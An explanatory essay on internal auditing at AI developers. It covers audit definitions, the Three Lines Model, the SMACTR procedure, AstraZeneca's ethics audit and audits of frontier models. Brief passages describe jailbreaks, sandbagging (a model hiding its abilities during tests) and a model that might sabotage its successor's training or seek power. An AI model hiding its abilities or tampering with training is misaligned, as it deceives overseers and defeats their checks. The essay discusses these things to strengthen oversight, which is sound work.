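# Internal auditing inside AI developers: how it can connect audits to development, and why it may not be enough

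## What internal audit means in an AI company

In internal auditing, an organisation's own employees check its work. Banks, listed companies and public bodies have long employed internal auditors. In an AI company, they may check a model before its release, the safeguards around it, or how executives decide that it is ready for customers. They work near the engineers and can, in principle, get a fault repaired before the product goes out, but they are paid by the company whose work they judge. It therefore matters both whether they can connect audits to development and whether a director, a regulator or a member of the public can rely on their reports. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists such an internal team among the four layers of checks that six technology companies promised in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

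### Audits, and what is not yet an audit

An audit needs an auditor, something to examine, and criteria set before the examination starts. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives the example of an accounting firm that checks whether a company's financial statement follows a recognised accounting standard. The definition in Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), *Can AI be Auditable?*, also requires an audit to be systematic, independent and based on evidence. Independence here means freedom from pressures and interests that could distort what an auditor examines, finds or reports. This is a demanding condition for an employee, and much of the dispute over internal auditing is about whether employees can meet it.

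Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of its chatbot to block requests for help with biological weapons. The filter is a control, a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, uses the word more broadly, for any action that manages risk and makes an organisation more likely to reach its goals. When engineers send the filter ten thousand requests, some harmful and some innocent, and count its mistakes, they are running an evaluation, a measurement of what a system can do or how it behaves. A group of people then does red teaming, a deliberate attack on one's own system to find its weak points, by trying every trick they can think of to get a forbidden answer past the filter.

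Neither exercise is an audit yet, because nobody has compared the engineers' error rate or the attackers' list of successful tricks with a requirement. The requirement might come from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. If the framework requires the filter to stop a certain share of attacks, an auditor can use the error rate and the list as evidence, check whether the engineers and the attackers did their work properly, and decide whether the filter passes.

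If it fails, the next step is remediation, which means fixing the problem and checking that the fix worked. Remediation is incomplete if the developer patches the filter but doesn't retry the tricks that got past it before.

If a control passes an audit, the auditor can give assurance, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that the control works as claimed. The IIA's glossary defines assurance as a statement "intended to increase the level of stakeholders' confidence" in how an organisation runs itself and handles risk, compared with established criteria. But a statement can raise confidence without evidence to justify it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes evidence in its definition. Schuett mentions a related worry from research on external auditing, that the appearance of being audited may improve an organisation's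 standing more than the substance of the audit does. He thinks internal audits might have the same problem.

An audit is external if the auditor does not belong to the audited organisation, regardless of who pays. By this definition, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, remained external when OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned it to test theirs (Schuett treats METR as an auditor, though METR does not see itself as one). Schuett notes that Birhane and colleagues instead look at whether a contract ties the auditor to the company, and by that test METR's commissioned work would count as internal. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a contract does create a tie that may influence a paid outsider.

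### Two things with one name

Schuett distinguishes two ways people use "internal audit". In the looser sense, it means any audit by employees of the organisation that built the system. They might examine a single model, an application or how the company makes decisions, and they might report to anyone. "In-house audit" is a better name for this, because it implies nothing about the auditor's position in the company.

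In corporate governance, an internal audit function is a standing team that evaluates whether a company's risk management and controls are adequate and whether they work. It is separate from senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. Its head is called the chief audit executive. Any audit this team does with its own staff is an in-house audit, but most in-house audits could take place in a company without an internal audit function.

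An in-house red team can be very good without being an internal audit function. Suppose a red team of ten employees, whose manager reports to the head of research, attacks a new model for three weeks before launch and finds a way to extract dangerous instructions from it. Their report goes to the head of research, who also has to deliver the model on time. She may order a fix, delay the launch, or decide that the risk is small enough to accept, and she may decide well. But nobody has to tell the board about the finding, and nobody has asked whether three weeks were enough, whether the team attacked the version that customers will get, or whether any fix worked. If the company announces that its model has "passed internal audit", a reader who knows the term from banking will wrongly assume that the red team has a protected position.

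Real teams can also be hard to classify. Anthropic has a team with an explicit mandate to show how its alignment strategies, its methods for making models behave as intended, could fail. Schuett suggests that internal auditors with enough technical skill might do similar work. Yet he concluded from public information that no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He added that companies may keep some of their structures private or give them other names, so his finding covers only what an outsider could see when he wrote. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence of assurance beyond narrow technical matters, such as outside tests of particular capabilities and security certificates. For the most part, nobody gave assurance on whether a company as a whole followed its own safety framework.

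### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to set out who checks whom. It began in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", and the IIA revised it in 2020 and again in July 2026. The latest version is mainly addressed to boards, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure has stayed the same. Most listed companies use some form of the model, and it is especially popular in finance.

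When a company is about to train a new model, the people who will train it and turn it into a product are the first line. They are responsible for its risks, so if the model needs a filter, they build and maintain it. A safety or risk team is the second line. It brings expertise the trainers may lack, designs tests for dangerous capabilities, monitors the results, and challenges the trainers when their interpretation seems too optimistic. An audit team, which neither trains models nor sets safety policy, is the third line. It examines whether the filter and the tests are good enough and reports its findings to both the board and management.

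| Team | Line | Typical question | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and product | First | Does the model work, and have we put the safeguards in? | Part of management |
| Safety or risk | Second | Have the trainers missed a danger or played it down? | Part of management, whatever its reporting line |
| Internal audit | Third | Can the board trust what both teams tell it? | Answers to the board |

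The IIA does not count a safety team as an auditor, even though the team spends much of its time finding fault with other people's work. Because its advice and challenges feed into management's decisions, the team is "never fully independent from management", even if its head can report directly to the board. If the safety team helped choose the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, someone else has to judge whether that threshold makes sense.

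A few fairly concrete arrangements distinguish the audit team from other in-house teams, and without enough of them it is an audit team in name only. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and budget, and can meet the chief audit executive without managers present. The auditors have free access to people and data, and management does not interfere in how they plan or carry out an audit. The auditors make no management decisions. They may advise engineers on the design of a filter, but if they take charge of the filter, they must not give assurance about it. The IIA applies the same rule to work they were responsible for until recently.

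The lines are roles, and a company can combine some of them. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measure how often it refuses are in both the first and second lines. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, thinks this vagueness has ruined the Three Lines Model. The 2026 text describes the second line as providing expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and he points out that information security, finance and even senior management could all fit that description. (The wording is less new than he suggests, because the IIA's previous paper listed the same four things.) His criticism is fair and applies with some force to AI developers, where the people who know enough to challenge a model's builders are often builders themselves. But it concerns the border between the first two lines. The border between management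 and the audit team matters more to anyone who wants to rely on an audit, and it is still reasonably clear.

External auditors and regulators stand outside all three lines and are more independent than any employee.

### What the board cannot see for itself

A board might want its own auditors because many of the reports it gets from executives are about the executives' own work. The board has to oversee risk and can replace the chief executive, but its non-executive members work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the board) is answerable for a task that the agent (here the executives) performs and knows far more about.

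When directors have to approve the release of a model, they may be shown a slide stating that the model's dangerous capabilities are below the company's threshold. They cannot rerun the tests, and they may not know who chose them, how hard the testers tried to bring the capabilities out, or whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. A chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, can report how large the risk is. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report, and might say, in Schuett's example, that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed". Directors may also believe that the company's safety framework is effective without knowing that parts of it have not been put into practice.

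In the best-known boardroom conflict at an AI developer, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he soon returned. According to press reports, they dismissed him partly because they felt he had withheld important facts and even lied to them. Schuett treats these reports with caution and does not claim that an internal audit function would have changed the outcome, which would be hard to know. He concludes only that a gap between what executives know and what directors know can have very large consequences. The stakes have grown since then, because OpenAI later published a safety framework under which the board could overrule management on certain decisions.

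Giving a board more reports does not always help. It may hear from the safety team, the compliance department, internal auditors and outside testers, each with its own terms and its own idea of what counts as a serious risk. Directors can tire of the reports while a gap between them goes unnoticed. The IIA wants these groups to plan and report together. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which only 9% of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals said that their organisation had a mature arrangement of this kind.

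### The case for and the case against

Supporters of internal auditing point to its advantages in access and timing. Employees can examine a model before anyone outside knows it exists, read internal records, attend the meeting where colleagues discuss a worrying test result, and return the following month. Gomez and colleagues expect this to provide deeper and more continuous assurance than most outsiders can offer. Verma and colleagues warn that an external audit after release may find a fault only after harm has spread. Internal auditing also keeps confidential material inside the company, and engineers who fear retaliation could take their concerns to a team that does not answer to their bosses. Auditors can remain independent while working in contact with the people who build the product. The IIA says that independence "does not mean complete isolation", and supporters hope that regular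 contact will help get the problems auditors find fixed.

Critics object that internal auditors are too close to the company. An auditor whose career depends on the company may soften a finding or avoid looking where a finding would be damaging. Over time, the people being audited can also gain influence over the auditor, which is called capture. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and a company in a hurry to release a model has reason to rush the ones it employs. Verma and colleagues report that the public and other outside parties do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom share the findings and each company runs its audits in its own way. Even Schuett, who wants every leading developer to have an internal audit function, considers external auditors an important complement and does not want society to depend on companies setting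 up internal audit voluntarily.

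## How an audit can follow a product from design to launch

Outside researchers and journalists usually test AI products after launch. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) wanted companies to audit their products earlier. Most of them worked at Google, though two, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later left after disputes with the company. The group had in mind cases like Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems, which found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men in products already on sale.

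Outsiders also see less, because companies often treat the training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. They typically send pictures or text to a finished system through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and study the output. This lets them measure how often a system fails on dark skin, but not tell whether the engineers had too few dark-skinned faces, labelled them badly or set a threshold in the wrong place. An employee can inspect the data. Before launch, the company can also still respond to the findings by collecting other pictures, narrowing the product's use or, as Raji and colleagues explicitly allow, abandoning the product.

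"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" described the audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but argued that developers of high-stakes systems should slow down.

In 2020 there were few agreed AI standards to audit against, so Raji and colleagues proposed using the company's own published AI principles. They knew that such principles had been criticized as vague and as holding nobody to account, but thought that auditing against them could still catch problems that ordinary quality assurance misses. A power plant, for example, can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Raji and colleagues also hoped that product teams would be less likely to dismiss an unwelcome result if the audit followed a fixed, open procedure. Surveys of tax auditing had suggested that companies respect an audit more when the auditors follow a set method.

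This plan is for an in-house audit by a dedicated team of employees, who report mainly to people inside the company and do not have to answer to the board.

### The five stages

Raji and colleagues named the procedure SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering the documents that the work leaves behind), testing and reflection. To illustrate it, they imagined a consultancy, Company X, whose principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, a photo-booth firm, wants software that takes the picture when a customer smiles. Another wants a tool for screening cases of possible child abuse. Because the example is invented, it shows how an audit would run but is not evidence that audits improve products. They also published a longer version of the photo-booth case, with templates for most of the documents, but it has no experimental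 results, interview transcripts or summary report.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out, and who writes it | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team's requirements document and a statement of the principles that apply | Auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment | Whether to take the project on, and for what use |
| Mapping | Old design records and interviews with staff | Auditors: a record of who does what, and interview findings. With the team's help: a system overview and a first list of possible failures | What to test first |
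| Artifact collection | The product team's documents on the model and its data | Auditors: a checklist of what is there and what is missing | Whether the audit can go on, and which data need attention |
| Testing | The system and the list of possible failures | Auditors: test results and a chart of risks | Which faults to repair before launch |
| Reflection | Everything above | Auditors: a final risk analysis and a summary report. Jointly with engineers: a plan for repairs | Launch, redesign or cancel |

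During scoping, the auditors read what the product is for, look at similar products and ask who is likely to be affected and how. They barely examine the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues also want the project reviewed by an internal ethics board that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions. The social impact assessment covers which harms might occur and how severe they would be in this setting. For the photo booth, the worst outcome the auditors foresee is an annoyed or excluded customer. For the child-abuse tool, they already have to consider that a bad model could contribute to a child's death or the break-up of a family. A company could reasonably refuse that project before anyone had written code.

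In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built which part and why. They interview engineers and managers and read the records of earlier versions, partly to catch decisions that look sensible alone but cause trouble together, such as one team's choice of dataset and another's choice of model. The auditors also look for value judgements hidden in technical settings. For example, engineers who tune a detector to miss fewer cases usually accept more false alarms, and they can't determine by measurement which mistake is worse.

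The auditors also start a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) at this point. Engineers in aerospace, chemical engineering and medical devices routinely use this method to anticipate how a design could fail. The auditors first read the literature, talk to designers and managers, and review known problems with the data and the models. Then they list the ways the product could fail and work out the effects of each. The more likely a failure is and the worse its effects would be, the more urgently they have to prevent it or prepare a response.

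In the photo booth, one possible failure is that the camera doesn't go off when the customer is happy with the pose. This mostly affects people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, and people from cultures with other conventions about smiling in photographs. For the child-abuse tool, the analysis would list at least two failures. A false alarm adds to the workload of overworked staff and may lead them to separate a family that could have recovered. If the tool misses a real case, a child who could have been rescued may be injured or killed. The tests should concentrate on failures like these.

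Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for ethical risks in large-scale AI products. People using FMEA can list only the failures they can imagine, so Raji and colleagues recommend also asking open "what if" questions and updating the list when tests reveal new failures.

### Checking the documents, and an error in the example

By the third stage, the product team should have documents ready for the auditors to collect. One is a model card, a short description of how engineers built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Another is a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin, collection method and suitable uses. The auditors tick these off on a checklist. If a document is missing, they may tell the team to write it or may write it themselves. Writing it themselves is practical but a little awkward,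 because they then judge the product partly on their own paperwork.

The imaginary smile detector learns from CelebA, a real collection of 202,599 face pictures that other researchers had labelled with attributes such as "smiling". Raji and colleagues filled in a datasheet for it. They reported that 58.1% of the faces were female and 42% male, that 77.8% belonged to people aged 45 or under, and that 14.2% had lighter skin and 85.8% darker. The collection looks fairly balanced by gender but not by age.

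The skin-tone shares are the wrong way round. They come from Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, who give 85.8% lighter and 14.2% darker. Their figures for sex and age match those in the datasheet. Separate measurements in *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) point the same way, with light skin over-represented in CelebAMask-HQ, a collection drawn from CelebA. (The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Merler and colleagues note that "lighter" and "darker" do not mean the same thing in every dataset they compare.)

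The mistake would matter in a real audit because one of the repairs proposed at the end of the example is to add more pictures of groups that are scarce in CelebA. A team that trusted the shares printed in the datasheet would collect more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. An auditor who only checked that the datasheet existed would miss the error.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. For the smile detector, they might alter pictures to confuse it, guided by the failures on their list. For the child-abuse tool, they would test profiles of many different families to see whether the model had learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They then chart each risk as high, middle or low, based on how likely the failure looked in the tests and how severe its consequences would be. In the photo-booth story, the auditors discover that the detector works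 less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. They also mark privacy as a risk, because a picture of a face is biometric data. The discovery is fictional, and Raji and colleagues give no error rates, so a reader can't tell how large the gap is supposed to be.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and finish the risk analysis. They and the engineers then write a plan for repairs. For the photo booth, the team might retrain the detector on more varied faces and treat a smile as a pose people like in photographs, without assuming it shows how they feel. It might also leave the automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to it on the screen, and explain how the firm stores the pictures. After these changes, Company X could approve the product. The child-abuse tool might be stalled or dropped.

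The auditors also assemble a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry. It holds the documents from the whole process, so that someone who was not there can later reconstruct the important decisions. The summary report condenses this file. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could also use such records, which would give them some of the inside view they normally lack.

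Auditors may have test results but no standard for deciding whether a product passes. Suppose the detector recognises 97% of smiles in one group and 91% in another. A commitment to "fairness" is too general to determine whether a six-point difference is acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise this question, point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and hope that people will develop similar thresholds for ethical questions. Until a company sets a threshold, two careful auditors could run the same tests and disagree about whether the product passed.

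### An audit inside a drug company

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) gives a detailed account of a real audit of a company outside the technology industry against its own AI principles. Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit in late 2021. They sat in on weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. They disclose that AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship and acknowledge that such ties can put researchers under pressure to report good news.

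AstraZeneca's audit was partly in-house and partly external. The company's internal audit function coordinated the work, an outside professional services firm carried it out, and the findings were for decision-makers inside the company. The auditors examined how AstraZeneca governed AI overall, then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents. They did not test any model or inspect any code or data, and one employee could not see what the audit had to do with AI.

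So the audit covered roughly the same ground as SMACTR's mapping and document stages, but did not include testing. Mökander and Floridi defend this approach, arguing that an audit of how people work requires less access to secret material and can improve systems the company has not built yet. But they also say that auditors cannot use it to verify how a self-learning system will affect people over time.

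Much of the difficulty was organisational. People disagreed about what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some statisticians and managers feared new layers of control over methods that had been standard for decades. AstraZeneca settled for a list of examples. The rules did not cover a routine statistical test during data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial. Business areas also had different ideas of risk. Researchers tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of financial and contractual risks. AstraZeneca spent six months drafting principles and another year spreading them, but during the audit some employees still did not know about the document that explained how to comply.

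AstraZeneca's experience also shows a limit to the argument that employees have better access. When auditors asked what data had gone into one system from an outside partner, a participant answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." If a company bought a system, its internal auditors may know little more about the training data than outsiders do.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three or four people working on it full-time. Another four or so full-time staff had been coordinating AI governance during 2020 and 2021. This is a lot of work for an audit without technical tests. To support auditing early, Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate from ordinary software engineering that a fault can cost up to 15 times as much to fix during testing as during design, though nobody has shown that the ratio holds for AI models.

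Managers at AstraZeneca talked to their teams about the principles because an audit was coming, and business areas set up controls so that they would have something to show. Some employees worried that preparing for the auditors was becoming the purpose. The researchers judged that discussions were most useful when the auditors put the checklist aside, asked open questions and argued with the company's experts about how one would measure fairness at all. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that they did not measure whether these changes in how people worked made any AI system safer or fairer.

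### What staff in technology companies report

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a broader view of this work in the technology industry. It draws on interviews, mostly from late 2019, with 26 people in 19 organisations who worked on "responsible AI", meaning efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent and safe. The findings depend on what these people said about their own employers. They are also not a representative sample, because 21 of them were in the United States and the researchers found many of them through earlier interviewees.

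At that time, much of the work depended on volunteers. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did it outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on their own. Organisations typically acted when a journalist or regulator forced them to, so employees learned to ask in meetings what would happen if the press found out. One interviewee described the usual response to a new concern as "Whose job is this?" In several companies, volunteers examined models that were heading for launch, and management created a full-time team only after seeing their findings. Those volunteers did what Raji and colleagues recommend, without being asked and at some risk to their careers.

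In a few organisations, several teams already shared responsibility for regular reviews before launch. But Rakova and colleagues were wary of relying on an audit method alone, because companies also needed procedures that gave auditors resources and made sure the results influenced decisions.

More recent research describes a more organised field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, people often discovered bias by chance and improvised a test. From 2023 on, researchers more often found specialised staff, regular fairness tests and standard documentation, and people's performance targets sometimes depended on how well they documented a model. Some companies had introduced internal audits and compulsory checklists. Deng and colleagues also describe a study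 by Vaast in which the same 26 practitioners gave interviews in 2020 and 2023, and reported that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

The old complaints continued, however. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Product teams often set the timetable, and in studies from 2024 and 2025 staff said they had time only for a superficial check for bias. Leaders resisted their work when it would cost money or delay a launch. People with the job title did not always have the training. Some ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to defend the model. A document trail like the one SMACTR produces could be complete and still contain such work.

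The figure of 120 counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Many of the people interviewed for those papers are also the ones who would most like a larger budget. Interviews were by far the most common method, with an average of 27 participants, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. The review's nine authors also have connections to the subject, since five work at Microsoft and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. But complaints about time and support recur from 2019 to 2025 across studies with different authors and methods, so they are probably not all exaggerated.

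It is harder to say how much of this applies to developers of the most capable models, because most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study, because the speed and stakes of their work may produce different problems. Deng and colleagues also expect responsibility to become harder to trace, because the developer of a general model may not see the data of the firms that build products on it, and those firms may not know why the developer designed the model as it did.

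### Who picks the systems, and who has to act

SMACTR starts once somebody has decided to audit a product. Raji and colleagues say they do not cover that decision, although they consider it just as important. They expect it to depend on the industry, the case and the audit team's resources. At AstraZeneca, the people under audit largely made the decision, because the company had no complete inventory of its AI systems and the auditors relied on the business areas to propose projects for closer examination. Mökander and Floridi do not report that anybody held back an embarrassing project. But a manager with one tidy project and one messy project would have reason to propose the tidy one, and the auditors would have no way of noticing.

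An internal audit function should do better here, since the board approves its audit plan. But directors can't put a system on the plan if they don't know it exists, so they first need an inventory of systems and a rule about which ones require an audit. AstraZeneca had part of such a rule but no inventory to apply it to. It classed systems as low, medium or high risk, according to the harm they could do and how far they acted without human judgement, and it had a board to review high-risk uses.

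SMACTR also doesn't require the company to respond to an audit. The auditors present their findings to managers and the product team and help write a repair plan, which leadership can use in deciding whether to launch, but nobody has to accept the plan or give reasons for rejecting it. Raji and colleagues sensibly advise auditors to identify the people who can act on the results, but those people may also have promised customers a launch date.

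One proposal is to let people at several levels of a company veto a product's launch. This was among the recommendations from a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings and 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary company could improve. Participants chose to attend because they cared about the subject, so the workshop is more a source of ideas than of evidence. Some papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe a similar idea, an algorithm review board modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Such boards were rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority, money or a fixed place in the development process.

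Giving auditors a veto over the launch also fits badly with their role, because whether to launch is a management decision. A safety executive could hold the veto instead. The company could require the product's owner to respond to each audit finding in writing by a fixed date, with either a fix or a reason for accepting the risk. The auditors would check whether the fixes worked and tell the board about any findings not answered before launch.

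## How in-house teams audit frontier models and how findings reach release decisions

An audit universe is a full inventory of the things internal auditors could examine. AstraZeneca did not have one. A developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would need one, and Gomez and colleagues propose building it by starting from a harm and working backwards. In their example, someone uses a model's hacking skills to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors work out the steps that would lead to the attack and mark every point at which the developer relies on something to stop it. Before release, an evaluation should measure how good the model is at hacking, and whoever approves the release should consider the result. After release, a filter should block the attacker's requests, monitoring should detect what the filter misses, and a response team should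 shut the attacker out. Auditors can examine each of these five points.

The chief audit executive then ranks the points by the risk that remains after existing controls, and proposes a plan to the board. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues sets aside 100 days for the hacking evaluation, 100 for the filter and 80 for the response team. The figures are made up, but if they are one person's working days, these three audits would take slightly more labour than AstraZeneca's entire audit.

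### The model, the systems around it, and the people who decide

Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether the developer is right about what a model can do and what it does. For the hacking evaluation, they could have someone else retest the model on the tasks that the evaluation team recorded as beyond it, with better tools and more attempts. If the model now solves a third of them, the first team underestimated it, and the people deciding on release were given a wrong number.

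Model audits get closer to the source of the danger than any other kind of audit. But their results go out of date quickly, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and the developer keeps changing the model. The work needs scarce specialists, and a failed test can hold up a launch. Testing only the model's behaviour also doesn't show whether a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief with the weights and enough computing power could run the model without any filter.

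Model-level tests used to be nearly sufficient, because a developer could argue that its model was not capable enough to do serious harm. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models have crossed developers' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so safety now depends on filters and other controls that sometimes fail. If attackers send a hundred thousand harmful requests, a filter that misses one in a thousand lets a hundred through.

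System-level audits cover the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. An auditor could pose as a malicious customer, send a series of hacking requests, and check whether the logs recorded the conversation, whether an alert went off, and whether a person read it and closed the account. Gomez and colleagues include a sample finding in which the company had deleted most of a suspicious conversation before investigators could read it. In their report, the auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days, and name a team that has to act and a deadline.

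An accurate filter can also fail because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons were not running on chats with contractors. Testing the filters' accuracy would not have revealed this, but an auditor might have found it by listing every route by which people reach the model and checking whether the filters were active on each. System-level auditors can't measure how often a jailbreak works, or whether the model was too dangerous to release at all.

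At the governance level, auditors look at who makes decisions and what information they have. They could reconstruct one past release decision from minutes, messages and interviews to establish who approved it, which test results the approvers had seen by that date, and whether the safety framework required anyone else's consent. They might discover that an executive signed before the last tests were finished, but they would not discover flaws in the tests themselves. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents when attackers broke in through a known, unpatched weakness in 2017.

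Anthropic published the results of a governance-level check on itself in October 2024, a year after it adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had replaced some test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its testing and revised the policy, extending the interval between evaluations to six months and acknowledging that it could not yet measure the margin with confidence.

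Rushed tests tend to be worse, which is a good reason for a longer interval. Still, the company that missed the deadline also decided how much the miss mattered and set the next deadline. An internal audit function could not have forbidden this, but it would have given the directors a second opinion.

Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest of the three, the least disruptive and the slowest to go out of date, and model-level audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. A company under pressure will be tempted to do only a governance audit and announce that it has been audited. Auditing at all three levels costs the most, but they consider it the most resilient choice because controls at one level can reveal or make up for a weakness at another.

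### What auditors with a line to the board could do

Schuett gives four reasons to be suspicious of a developer's own evaluations, and a job for internal auditors in each case.

The developer may never have tested for a certain capability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other companies test for through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A model may also behave differently in the laboratory than when customers use it. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later results from initial ones. If their predictions keep failing, decision-makers should give initial results less weight.

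He also worries that the people who test a model during its training are often the people building it, who want to finish it. They may respond to a concerning score by deciding, consciously or not, that the test was badly designed. An auditor could sit in on that discussion and ask what score they would have accepted as evidence of a problem. Finally, most evaluations record what a model does without explaining why. Their results would be misleading if a model learned to hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for this deception themselves.

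A company's own engineers may overestimate its security defences, so Schuett suggests that internal auditors hire an outside red team to try to break in.

He also wants them to verify that the company follows its safety framework. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pausing development or release if their safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. They might complete all the paperwork without fulfilling the purpose of the commitment, and auditors who attend the meetings and interview the staff have some chance of noticing this.

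This job has since become harder at Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying a model in some circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An auditor can check a list of safeguards fairly easily, but checking compliance with this commitment would require judging how far the company is ahead of its rivals, with far less access to them than to the company.

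Schuett speculates about how internal auditors might have affected OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, which followed six months of safety research and testing. He thinks they would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods for assessing risk. If the flaws were serious, the auditors would have told the board, which might have started an investigation, and the company might have spent weeks or months improving the methods and repeating the assessment. The case is hypothetical, but it shows roughly how an internal audit finding would reach a release decision. The auditors can't stop the launch themselves, but they can tell the directors that the evidence for it is weak, and the directors can demand better evidence.

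The last benefit Schuett lists is that whistleblowers can turn to internal auditors. For example, an engineer might believe that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for objecting. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who can take the matter to the board. Schuett admits that internal auditors don't typically play this role.

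Anthropic has a similar channel with a different design. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, to the executive responsible for the policy or to at least one executive who does not work under that person. If a complaint is about the responsible executive, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, including unproven ones, and the company promises to protect the people who make them. This covers much of what Schuett wanted, but except for complaints about the responsible executive, reports go to management first, and management investigates them.

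### Who checks the work at Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic described how one of its teams had criticised a major safety document. In that document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps write code inside Anthropic might tamper with the training of its successor. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Claude Opus 4, the model they mainly studied, did not seem to have consistent dangerous goals or the ability to reliably carry out complicated sabotage undetected.

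Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail, reviewed the report internally. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review. The team saw evidence unavailable to the public. According to Bowman's description of the process in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team fact-checked everything, redid the analysis of many of the results and wrote what amounted to a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR, which reviewed the report externally, also received a draft of the internal critique.

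Partly in response to the criticism, Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen. The work also supported changes to training that were meant to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor and a more faithful record of how it reaches its answers. Supporters of internal auditing hope for this kind of link between audit and development, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the in-house reviewers, since Bowman and colleagues also credit METR and the work of drafting the report. The report covered models that Anthropic had already deployed, so the review could influence later models but could not have delayed the release of those models. Bowman and colleagues also left some disagreements with the reviewers unresolved because they preferred to publish rather than wait for a consensus.

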